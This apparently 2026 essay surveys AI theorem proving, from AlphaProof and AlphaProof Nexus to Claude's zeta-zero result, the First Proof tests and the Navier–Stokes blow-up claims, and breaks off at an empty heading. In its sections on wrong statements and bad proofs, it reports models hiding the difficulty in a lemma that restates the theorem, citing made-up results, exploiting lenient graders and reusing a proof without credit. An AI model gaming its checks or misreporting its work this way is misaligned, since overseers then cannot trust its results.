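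The unit distance disproof has a similar structure. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, two lemmas, which they call "the key novelty", contain almost all of the argument. Each can be proved in about a paragraph for a reader who knows the field.

The number of steps in a proof also depends on what counts as a step. In Metamath, a proof checker whose only rule is to substitute one string of symbols for another, proving 2 + 2 = 4 takes a small tree of steps. In Lean, a single command can do it, because somebody has already written a procedure for arithmetic. A large library like Mathlib shortens proofs in the same way, but it adds options at each step, since any of its theorems might be useful.

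### How proofs differ from chess

Nearly three years before Jacobs, Kevin Buzzard compared mathematics to board games in *Will Computers Outsmart Mathematicians?* (2021). He described theorem proving as a game with a finite list of rules, which made it a natural target for AI after chess and Go, but added that people play it on an infinite board. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) draws the same distinction. Chess and Go have a vast but finite number of positions, while a mathematical statement can be about infinitely many numbers.

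The moves in a proof are also unlimited. A chess player usually has a few dozen to choose from, but a step in a proof can introduce any number, formula or construction. AlphaProof, for example, had to produce the step of taking remainders after division by ab + 1 without a list of moves to choose from. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, point out that a program therefore has to generate its own options, and that if all of them fail, it has no information about where to look next.

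Mistakes are also harder to learn from in a proof than in chess. A weak chess move doesn't necessarily lose the game, so exploring it can still be informative, but a step in a proof can replace a true goal with an impossible one. To prove that 5 + 1 ≤ 3 + 4, a program might try to prove that 5 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ 4, since together these would be enough. But 5 ≤ 3 is false, so any further work on it is wasted. The mistake is obvious here, but in a harder case the program could spend most of its time on an impossible goal.

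A proof must also cover every case it creates, whereas a chess program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. If a step splits a goal into five parts, and a theorem-proving program has an independent 90% chance of proving each, its chance of proving all five is 59%.

Chess programs learn from opponents of their own strength. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) notes that theorem proving "is not a two-player game by default", and looks for a way to make it one. A common substitute is to train two models, a conjecturer and a prover, as in Hilton's training loop. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes a system called STP, which trains the conjecturer to produce statements that the prover can only just prove.

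Self-play in theorem proving is more like teaching than competing. A chess opponent tries to win, but a conjecturer, which proposes statements for a prover to prove, would teach the prover nothing if the prover always failed. Most existing theory about self-play covers contests, so *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* examines when a conjecturer and prover can keep enlarging the set of theorems they can prove. Even if they can, the new theorems may not be ones that anybody wants. A program that plays chess against itself still gets better at chess, but a prover could become very good at a kind of mathematics that only its conjecturer produces.

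A half-finished proof is harder to score than a chess position. A chess program can count the pieces or play the game to its end, because every game ends. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), a language model looking for a proof gets little or no feedback until the proof is complete. The paper suggests having the system set its own intermediate goals, or lemmas, and counting each one proved as progress. But a lemma can be true and still not help prove the theorem. Estimating how much work remains is also hard. De Rezende reports in *Automatability* that, for several systems of logic, even approximating the length of the shortest proof is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

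Finally, every game of chess starts from the same position and has the same aim, while in mathematics somebody has to decide what to prove. Gödel's exception for setting up axioms covers part of that decision, but mathematicians also keep inventing new questions within existing axioms.

Some of the differences make finding a proof easier than playing chess. A chess player has a clock and an opponent who exploits mistakes. One of Hilton's readers noted that failed attempts at a proof do no harm. A program can also keep any useful lemma it proves along the way.

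### The argument from Go

In Boston Review, Michael Harris reports that mathematicians have been circulating an argument with growing urgency. It holds that AlphaZero mastered Go after people said AI never could, and that Go and mathematics are both games, so AI will "solve" mathematics too. Harris rewrites the argument in logical symbols, which makes it easy to see that it lacks the premise that what is true of one game is true of every other. Charades is also a game, but AlphaZero's success at Go doesn't imply that it can play charades. Harris also doubts that mathematics is a game at all.

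He is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. But the argument is more convincing as an induction, a generalisation from past cases: AI has mastered one game after another that people expected to be too hard for it, so it will probably master the next. No inductive argument is logically valid, including the argument that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. The strength of this one depends on whether the next case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that made those successes possible.

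Proof-finding, like chess and Go, has exact rules and a result that software can check. These similarities are a much better basis for comparison than calling them all games, which is too vague. But AlphaZero also relied on a fixed set of moves, an opponent of equal strength and games that always ended. Proof-finding has none of these, so AI's success at Go supports the forecast only if developers can find substitutes.

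History is also a reason not to rely on the resemblance to chess alone. The rules of proof were as exact in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, as they are now, yet no AI system solved a famous open problem without human help until May 2026. If mathematics suited machine search as well as chess does, this should have happened much sooner.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

Counting steps can make a proof seem harder than it is, because experts do most steps without thinking. In his reflection on the unit distance disproof, published by Alon and colleagues, Gowers suggests instead measuring a proof's hint length, the smallest number of bits of advice that would let an expert reconstruct it. He developed the idea with members of his automatic theorem proving group at Cambridge.

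This definition needs an adjustment, because an expert can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possible hints. Gowers therefore proposes a measure something like

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof from the hint. Suppose, for example, that an expert would need a billion hours to find a proof unaided, 1,000 hours with a good ten-bit hint, and ten hours with a 30-bit hint that gives away nearly everything. With no hint the formula gives about a billion. With ten bits it gives 1,024 + 1,000 = 2,024, and with 30 bits it is back to about a billion. The lowest figure, 2,024, is the fairest measure of difficulty. A proof doesn't become easy just because somebody could dictate it.

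Gowers admits that the formula is rough. It leaves out the time needed to explore the possible hints, which could be considerable if the expert has to work on each for a while before giving up. It also treats all hints of the same length alike, although some are much more surprising than others. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit if the alternative is "look for a proof". But to someone who thinks a conjecture has a 5% chance of being false, the same advice carries about 4.3 bits of information, because 2^4.3 is roughly 20.

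For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks the hints might go like this:

- Look for a counterexample.
- Generalise the standard construction, which is Erdős's grid.
- Try a sequence of number systems of increasing degree, but keep the primes involved within a fixed size.

Gowers expects that a "hint book" of common advice would have very short codes for the first two ideas. The third came from Will Sawin, who thought that an expert might still need more help after it. By that stage the expert is already thinking about number systems, so a general suggestion to let the system vary might provide much of the third idea, even though it looks specialised. Many of the remaining ideas were already in the literature, so a hint to "look it up" would be enough for those. The total seems to him fairly short.

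He contrasts this with a related problem of Erdős's, which asks how few different distances there can be among n points in the plane. Guth and Katz proved that there must be at least a constant times n/log n, which is very close to the number in Erdős's grid. Their proof brought unexpected tools into the subject, which other mathematicians then used on many more problems. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed quite a lot more hints to find this proof, though he says he is "speculating wildly". Nobody has measured the hint length of either proof, and doing so would be difficult now that the experts know the answers.

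Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought that the AI had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening thinking that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the AI had disproved it, and he was relieved, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

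He was only partly relieved. AI's advantage might be limited to proofs of short hint length, where it helps to know the whole literature and be able to pursue unlikely ideas. But he could see that limit lasting another two years only if AI were, for some fundamental reason, much less efficient than people at exploring possible hints. He saw no obvious sign of that in the model's recorded reasoning, though he acknowledged that each step might involve a lot of hidden work. If AI is about as efficient as people, he thought, it should soon solve many problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than expected. Even if it never found proofs of long hint length, people would struggle to compete, because they find those proofs very difficult too.

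Efficiency matters so much because every extra bit doubles the number of possible hints. A machine that can test a thousand times as many hints as a person gains only about ten bits. Being a thousand times more likely to guess the right hint early helps as much as a thousandfold increase in computing. So if people were far better than AI at guessing which ideas to try, they could stay ahead on the hardest proofs for a long time, but if they are only slightly better, more computing will make up the difference.

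The Riemann hypothesis would be an excellent test of whether AI can find a proof when given long hints. But nobody can write those hints until mathematicians understand the proof, and one would then have to subtract any hints that Alpöge supplied.

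## Can a trained model guide the search well enough?

Jacobs imagined a language model suggesting the next step in Lean or Coq while a computer searched through the suggestions. Language models have since become good enough guides to solve open problems, though mostly not in the way he described. In the formal approach, a system writes its proofs in Lean and uses Lean's responses to guide the search. In the informal approach, a model reasons in ordinary language, and formal checking comes later or not at all.

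### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

AlphaProof is the best-known system to work roughly as Jacobs imagined. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, and Chen and Jiang (2026) go through it in detail in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

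AlphaProof treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is the list of statements it still has to prove. A move is a Lean command, called a tactic, which either fails or changes what remains to be proved. Every move subtracts a point, so the shortest proof gets the best score. When a move splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts. If one part needs 3 more moves and the other needs 10, the score drops by 10. This scoring favors splits that divide the difficulty evenly.

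A neural network ranks the tactics worth trying in each position and estimates how many moves remain. The search uses it in a repeated cycle:

1. Start from the theorem and follow the moves that have looked best so far, with some allowance for moves it has rarely tried.
2. On reaching an unexplored position, take several tactics from the network and run them in Lean.
3. Estimate how far each new position is from a complete proof.
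4. Use these estimates to update the scores of the moves that led there.

If a goal has split into parts, the search starts with the part that looks hardest, since that part determines the score.

DeepMind first trained the network on text and code, then on human-written Lean proofs. The third stage, reinforcement learning, needed far more formal problems than people had produced, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean. This yielded some 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

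Mistranslations do less harm in this process than Hilton feared, because a wrong translation is usually still a precise statement that AlphaProof can train on. Some will have trivial proofs, but a scheduling program gave priority to statements that AlphaProof had never solved or had solved only sometimes, so the trivial ones should soon have dropped down the list.

For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand to make sure the translations were right. AlphaProof then generated variations on the contest problems, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those too. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took up to three days per problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

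### AlphaProof's successor

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a new DeepMind system in which a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leads the search. The model receives a Lean file containing a theorem and the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. It drafts a plan for the whole proof rather than choosing one tactic, often including several lemmas with placeholders of their own. Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the draft. If the proof is still incomplete when a session ends, the model leaves notes for the next session on what went wrong.

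The full system can also send unproved lemmas to the original AlphaProof. The full system keeps a shared pool of draft proofs, which cheaper models compare and rate the way chess federations rate players. It needs these ratings because Lean can confirm that a proof is complete but can't measure how promising an incomplete one is.

One problem it solved had been open since 1996. It concerns the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and those whose digits in base 4 are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of a number from the first list and a number from the second make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

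They don't, and the closeness of 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 suggests why. The largest number below 243 on the first list is 121, and the largest below 256 on the second is 85, which add up to 206. Any sum that uses a larger number from either list is at least 243, so nothing from 207 to 242 is a sum. Powers of 3 and 4 come close to each other infinitely often, and the proof uses the resulting gaps to show that the sums' share gets as close to zero as one likes for suitable values of N.

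In one recorded attempt, Gemini drafted a plan and AlphaProof proved the lemmas about the sizes of the two sets, but not the central one about their sums. Gemini then split the central lemma into smaller ones about finding powers of 3 and 4 that are close together and then bounding the gaps near them. These made the search manageable, and AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

DeepMind ran the full system on 353 of Erdős's open problems. The system solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved.

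| System | How it searches | Solved, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof alone | Chooses one Lean tactic at a time | 0 |
| Basic loop with smaller Gemini models | Drafts and revises whole proofs | 0 |
| Basic loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Drafts and revises whole proofs | 9 |
| Full system | Also uses AlphaProof and rated drafts | 9 |

The full system's perfect score is uninformative because the test used the nine problems it had already solved. AlphaProof, which is closest to what Jacobs described, solved none of them by itself. Jacobs also wrote that language models "don't need to be very smart" to guide a search, but the basic loop failed completely with weaker models. The full system was still two to five times cheaper than the basic loop on two of the problems, so searching tactic by tactic may remain useful for filling in details.

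### What the search costs

Formal proof search has become very cheap for contest problems. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that uses a freely available model to find Lean proofs. The service costs 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts, on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition. Two other systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

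The cost of solving open problems is harder to estimate. DeepMind's figure of a few hundred dollars per problem leaves out the 344 problems its system failed to solve. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the nine solutions would have cost nearly $12,000 each. Even that may be too low, because the failed searches ran until they reached a limit of 3,000 sessions. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable took a lot of computing.

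Leaving out failures also distorts comparisons between systems. A system can look cheap partly because it fails on the expensive problems. *h1* (2026), for example, compares a newer system's costs with those of AlphaProof Nexus only for successful searches. This excludes the problem about base 3 and base 4, because all of h1's attempts at it ran into Lean's time limits.

The search is still affordable. Twelve thousand dollars is much less than a mathematician's annual salary, and a company can accept a low success rate if it has enough problems to try.

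### The informal route

A model on the informal route works through a problem in ordinary language, trying an approach, looking for mistakes and starting again if necessary. This is also a kind of search, but the options are ideas, calculations and analogies the model comes up with as it goes.

Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score each attempt. If the problem has a known numerical answer, software can compare the model's answer with it. A proof needs a grader, which can be another model. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes training such a grader and then having the system refine many candidate proofs and select among them. The system scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

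Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already achieved gold-medal scores at that Olympiad with models that worked in ordinary language. DeepMind had tried such a model alongside AlphaProof a year earlier and called the results promising. Nobody had to translate the problems into Lean for these models.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to check the results. DeepMind built a research system called Aletheia on Gemini Deep Think, the model behind its 2025 gold. Aletheia repeatedly writes, checks and corrects a solution, and it can search the web to check that a result exists before citing it. Chen and Jiang report that it went through 700 of Erdős's problems, solved four by itself and found that nine others already had published solutions. But experts had to grade 200 of its candidate solutions to find the 13 (6.5%) that were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

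As far as the companies have disclosed, the informal route also led to most of the main results of 2026. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in prose, and mathematicians checked the argument. Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function began in prose, with a Lean version added afterwards. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify because Alpöge released it in Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Whatever role Lean played in completing the proof, at least that part of the work was a search for ideas.

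The two routes are also becoming more alike. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that the strongest systems of both kinds now give a language model tools and let it work in repeated steps. One difference is that AlphaProof Nexus writes in Lean, while Gemini plans its proofs in English.

Jacobs was therefore right that a language model could make the search feasible. But it has helped more with choosing the approach and the intermediate results, which largely determine how much searching is needed, than with narrowing the choice of the next formal step, where he expected it to help most.

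### A documented search

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an informal search in unusual detail. The search concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which its value is zero) control how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them.

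Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first round, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. By Gowers's measure, being able to test 650 equally likely ideas is equivalent to a hint of a little over nine bits, so a hint of that size wasn't enough, at least with the ideas Claude had listed.

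*Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* reports that 106 of the failed ideas had produced something worth keeping. Claude recorded where each had got stuck, which parts still held and what would justify trying it again. It consulted this record at the start of the second round, and about 12 hours later one of the leftover results filled an important gap in a new argument.

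The second round lasted a day and a half. Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on separate tasks. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The subagents also ran thousands of numerical tests on known zeros, a quick way to discard a false claim before anyone tries to prove it.

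The first real advance came from a subagent called E2. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is a transcript of its work, which took just over three and a half hours. The coordinating copy of Claude had told E2 to develop one idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. That idea did not work, but E2 used the same mathematical object in a different way to argue that at least half the zeros are on the line. Another subagent raised the fraction to two thirds, and further refinement brought it to 67.25%.

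### The idea behind the result

The proof builds on Hugh Montgomery's 1973 work, which had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. His method adds up contributions from the zeros, and these contributions are certain to be positive only if all the zeros are on the critical line. Claude's proof allows negative contributions and counts how many positive ones there must be.

To do this it uses a quadratic form, which is an expression like x² + y² − z². This one has two positive directions, x and y, and one negative direction, z. In simplified form, the proof constructs a much larger expression from the zeros, with these properties:

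- A zero on the line that occurs only once (a simple zero) contributes one positive direction.
- A repeated zero on the line also contributes just one, although it counts as two or more zeros.
- Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes at most one positive direction, along with a negative one.

Suppose there are 100 zeros, and a calculation using the primes shows that the expression has at least 75 positive directions. If only 49 of the zeros were simple and on the line, the other 51 could contribute at most 25 positive directions, for a total of 74. So at least 50 of the zeros must be simple and on the line. A more careful version of this argument raises the proportion from half to two thirds, and a better choice of weights raises it to 67.25%. Claude presents the full argument in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*.

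Most of the ingredients were already available. Other mathematicians had shown how to use much of Montgomery's method without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and Enrico Bombieri had studied the quadratic form in 2000. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* notes that people had already reached 67.25% by assuming that all the zeros lie close to the line. Claude found a way to do without that assumption. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says the problem needed "a new real idea", which the result seems to provide. He saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would allow exceptions, as long as they became vanishingly rare.

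### How good a guide Claude was

Only two of the 45 subagents that worked on ideas developed the ones that mattered. That success rate was good enough because failed attempts cost little. The two rounds produced 31 million output tokens (words or parts of words), which would cost $3,100 even at $100 per million, not counting the text that the subagents read.

Sumner contributed little beyond choosing the problem and sending messages like "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks this encouragement helped, because Claude's early responses were pessimistic about making any progress. If so, Claude could suggest promising ideas but was too ready to abandon the search, a fault that Jacobs didn't consider.

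The checking was thorough, though not very independent. Subagents reviewed the proof, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Three of them separately looked for errors in a draft, and one found a gap and a way to repair it. But they were all copies of the same model and could have missed the same errors. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, two outside experts looked at it on short notice, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version. The literature search didn't settle who deserved credit. Anthropic's original announcement omitted a mathematician named Aryan from the list of people whose work Claude had used, and Anthropic added the name in a revised version.

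Most of what outsiders know about the search comes from Claude. Anthropic says that Claude wrote the account of the campaign from its logs without human editing, and that nobody has independently verified the intermediate mathematics in it. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it is a reason for some caution about the account's description of how Claude found it.

### Proving the wrong statement

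Hilton's argument that AI can train itself past the human level depends on automatic checking. Lean checks proofs automatically, but the statements being proved can still be wrong. The problem about base 3 and base 4 originally referred to the "density" of the sums without specifying which kind. AlphaProof Nexus first solved it for a kind that requires the share of sums to approach a limit. Erdős's question was then amended to the version described above, and the system solved that too.

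Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. In this case the mistake was recoverable, because numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version and the system proved that it worked.

Some translation errors can be caught automatically. Before attempting a conjecture about a number sequence, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. If the sequence should begin 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and the definition gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the translation is wrong. But a definition can give the right first terms and wrong ones later, and most mathematical statements don't have a list of known values to test against.

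When Lean checks a long proof, people only have to check the final statement and the definitions it uses. Anthropic says that when Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line goal, while Claude's agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A mistake in an intermediate statement could waste effort, but it couldn't make the final theorem false, because Lean checked the whole proof.

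This makes mistranslation manageable for a single famous theorem, but nobody can read all of the millions of statements used in training. AlphaProof's success shows that training can tolerate many bad translations, but not that the resulting system will be good at the mathematics that people intended.

### Rewarding bad proofs

On the informal route, the grader can be wrong, and this matters more as problems get harder. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and 1% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's 100,000 attempts are correct, the grader accepts 50,000 correct proofs and 500 incorrect ones, which is a useful training signal. But suppose the problems are so hard that only one attempt in a thousand is correct. The grader then accepts 100 correct proofs and 999 incorrect ones, so about 90% of the rewards go to mistakes. The model will then learn to write whatever kind of incorrect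 proof the grader misses, which will make the grader even less accurate.

Known answers avoid some of this, but developers won't have them for problems beyond human ability. In a reply to a comment on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton guessed that recent informal systems still depended on numerical answers or reference solutions.

*LeanMarathon* presents complete Lean proofs as the way to close the gap that Aletheia's low success rate revealed. Such proofs would rule out logical errors, but a system could still misread the problem and solve the wrong one. An agent that can edit the whole file might also change the theorem into something easier, so AlphaProof Nexus marks the parts that the model may alter and checks at the end that the statement is still acceptable. Anthropic used a separate program called Comparator to check that Claude's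 zeta proof establishes the original statement.

Giving credit for unfinished proofs would create a different weakness. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated drafts on problems that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to solve, they often found that the system had put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. If such a draft had ten lemmas and the model proved the nine easy ones, a score based on the fraction proved would be 90%, despite no real progress. Other drafts relied on "known" results that the model had made up. Lean prevented any of these drafts from passing as a complete proof.

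### Finding problems of the right difficulty

AlphaProof could learn from statements it sometimes solved, and enough of its 80 million statements were of this kind for it to reach Olympiad level. Research problems increase in difficulty much less evenly. AlphaProof Nexus failed on more than 97% of the Erdős problems, so a system that trained only on that list would have little to learn from.

Making variations on a hard problem is a promising way to fill the gap. One can drop a condition, try a special case or ask for a weaker conclusion, as mathematicians do when they are stuck. This worked for AlphaProof at the Olympiad, though each problem took several days on Google's AI chips, according to Chen and Jiang. The method works only if the system can solve some of the variations and doing so helps with the original. A problem that needs an entirely new theory may have easy variations that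 don't help with the hard part.

Software could also propose the problems. AlphaProof Nexus proved a conjecture about networks that a program called Graffiti had generated in 1996. But that is one example, and Hilton's plan needs a steady supply of such problems.

AI has now proved things that no human had managed to prove, as Hilton expected, but it is much less clear that it did so by his method. The companies behind the most famous results have not disclosed enough about their training to show how much of the success came from automatically generated problems and formal checking, and how much from larger models, human solutions or more time to reason. AlphaProof is the clearest example of Hilton's training loop, but a general language model did far better than AlphaProof on the nine Erdős problems.

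### Starting from human mathematics

AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and its own games, but these mathematical systems all started with more. AlphaProof trained on human text and human Lean proofs before it began learning from its own attempts, and its 80 million statements came from problems people wrote. AlphaProof Nexus has been most successful in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where people have already built a good library of Lean definitions and theorems.

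Claude's work on the zeta function drew even more directly on human mathematics by combining results that specialists had published over several decades. Claude may also have picked up their pessimism. Anthropic suggests that it at first doubted it could make progress because it had learned in training how difficult open problems are. Human writing can therefore mislead a model as well as inform it, especially about problems that most people consider hopeless.

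## What AI has proved, how often it fails and what people contributed

Since May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, AI companies have announced one famous result after another. We can't tell from these announcements how often the same systems fail. To measure that, somebody has to choose the problems before the attempts start and then publish all the results, which a few groups have done.

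### Tests that count failures

First Proof, run by a group of university mathematicians, is the most careful of these tests. Its problems come from real research, and the contributors have solved them but not published the solutions. In February 2026 the organisers released ten problems, gave anyone interested a week to try them, and didn't grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. The organisers ran each AI system themselves, gave it no help after the first prompt and stopped it after 24 hours. Thirty specialists then refereed the answers as they would for a journal, knowing the systems only by code names.

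Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams had built around publicly available models. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Any errors in a passing answer had to be ones that the referees would trust a specialist to fix without a second check. On two more problems, the best attempt might have worked after substantial repairs. No system made much progress on the last problem.

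Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven problems basically right. The other three systems together therefore solved at most one problem that it had not. This overlap fits Litt's complaint that models tend to solve the same problems, though the university teams' programs may have relied on the same few models.

Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. The comparison favoured the mathematicians, because the organisers only accepted problems that a person had already solved, which guaranteed a human score of ten out of ten. They also tried the candidate problems on several models beforehand and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published work. But no problem required a proof longer than eight pages. The systems weren't superhuman by Hilton's standard, which allows two hours for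 a formal proof, because they failed on three problems even with 24 hours to find an informal one.

The time a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Three specialists needed four to five weeks to prove that a randomly shaken string that gets a sharp push wherever its height is zero cannot have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. One AI system also proved this, using a different method that impressed the referees. The one problem that no system solved was about ways of mapping one four-dimensional box onto another. Larry Guth had proved that result as a young researcher in about two weeks, spending only a third of his working time on it.

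The systems did best when they could adapt a published proof. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. For First Proof he rewrote the problem so that his theorem no longer applied directly. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof into the new setting. Several of their solutions reused his terminology and even his labels without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues say a human author who did this would have been accused of plagiarism.

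The bad proofs often covered the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step, with only an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result.

Those were the public models of May 2026, and the organisers scheduled a third batch for August to October. The FrontierMath benchmark better shows how fast AI has improved. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become so easy for the best models that it could no longer distinguish between them.

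Unlike First Proof, which grades proofs, FrontierMath grades final answers, so a model can get full marks by spotting a pattern and correctly guessing that it continues, without being able to prove it. OpenAI had also paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to nearly all of them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on problems where software can score any attempt. A language model rewrites programs that each construct a mathematical object, and the system keeps the programs whose objects score best. One such problem is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 2025.

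Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short of it for the other eight. Its improvement rate of about a third isn't directly comparable with AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5% success rate on Erdős's problems, because breaking a record doesn't usually settle a question. For example, AlphaEvolve showed that 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, but nobody knows whether that is the maximum.

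### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with internal friction. The Millennium problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. An outside force may act on the fluid if it is also smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that such a blow-up can happen.

The approach came from Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They build a flow out of infinitely many layers, each with finer detail than the last. Tao (2026) explains that the coarser motion amplifies the finer motion exponentially, so that the latter takes over just in time for the next layer. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but when they combined the layers, the total force was no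 longer smooth. OpenAI's 10,000 agents found a way around this in 88 hours, after sending one another almost five million messages. Another AI model then took 17 hours to write a formal proof. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, while later reports put it at $10 million.

People chose the problem, and they had reason to think it was within reach. OpenAI says it was responding to rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The two had instead used AI models, including OpenAI's, to extend the same approach to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and they announced their result 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. In Gowers's terms, the rumours were a useful hint because they made success more likely and a very expensive search easier to justify.

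Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have seen and benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies all the allegations, according to Scientific American. It accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first for the Euler equations, but claims credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Millennium problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Even if OpenAI's denial is true, its agents did not have to invent the general strategy.

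Lean accepted the formal proof, but Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that this proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true, though readers who want to learn why can't assume that Lean has checked the written argument.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster went further, using AI heavily to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. They used a computer to find a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

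Such a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Suppose a swirl takes one second to turn into a copy of itself that is half the size and moves twice as fast. The copy has half as far to go at twice the speed, so it repeats the process in a quarter of a second. The next copy takes a sixteenth of a second, and so on. These times add up to one and a third seconds, during which the speed doubles infinitely many times.

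### The October release

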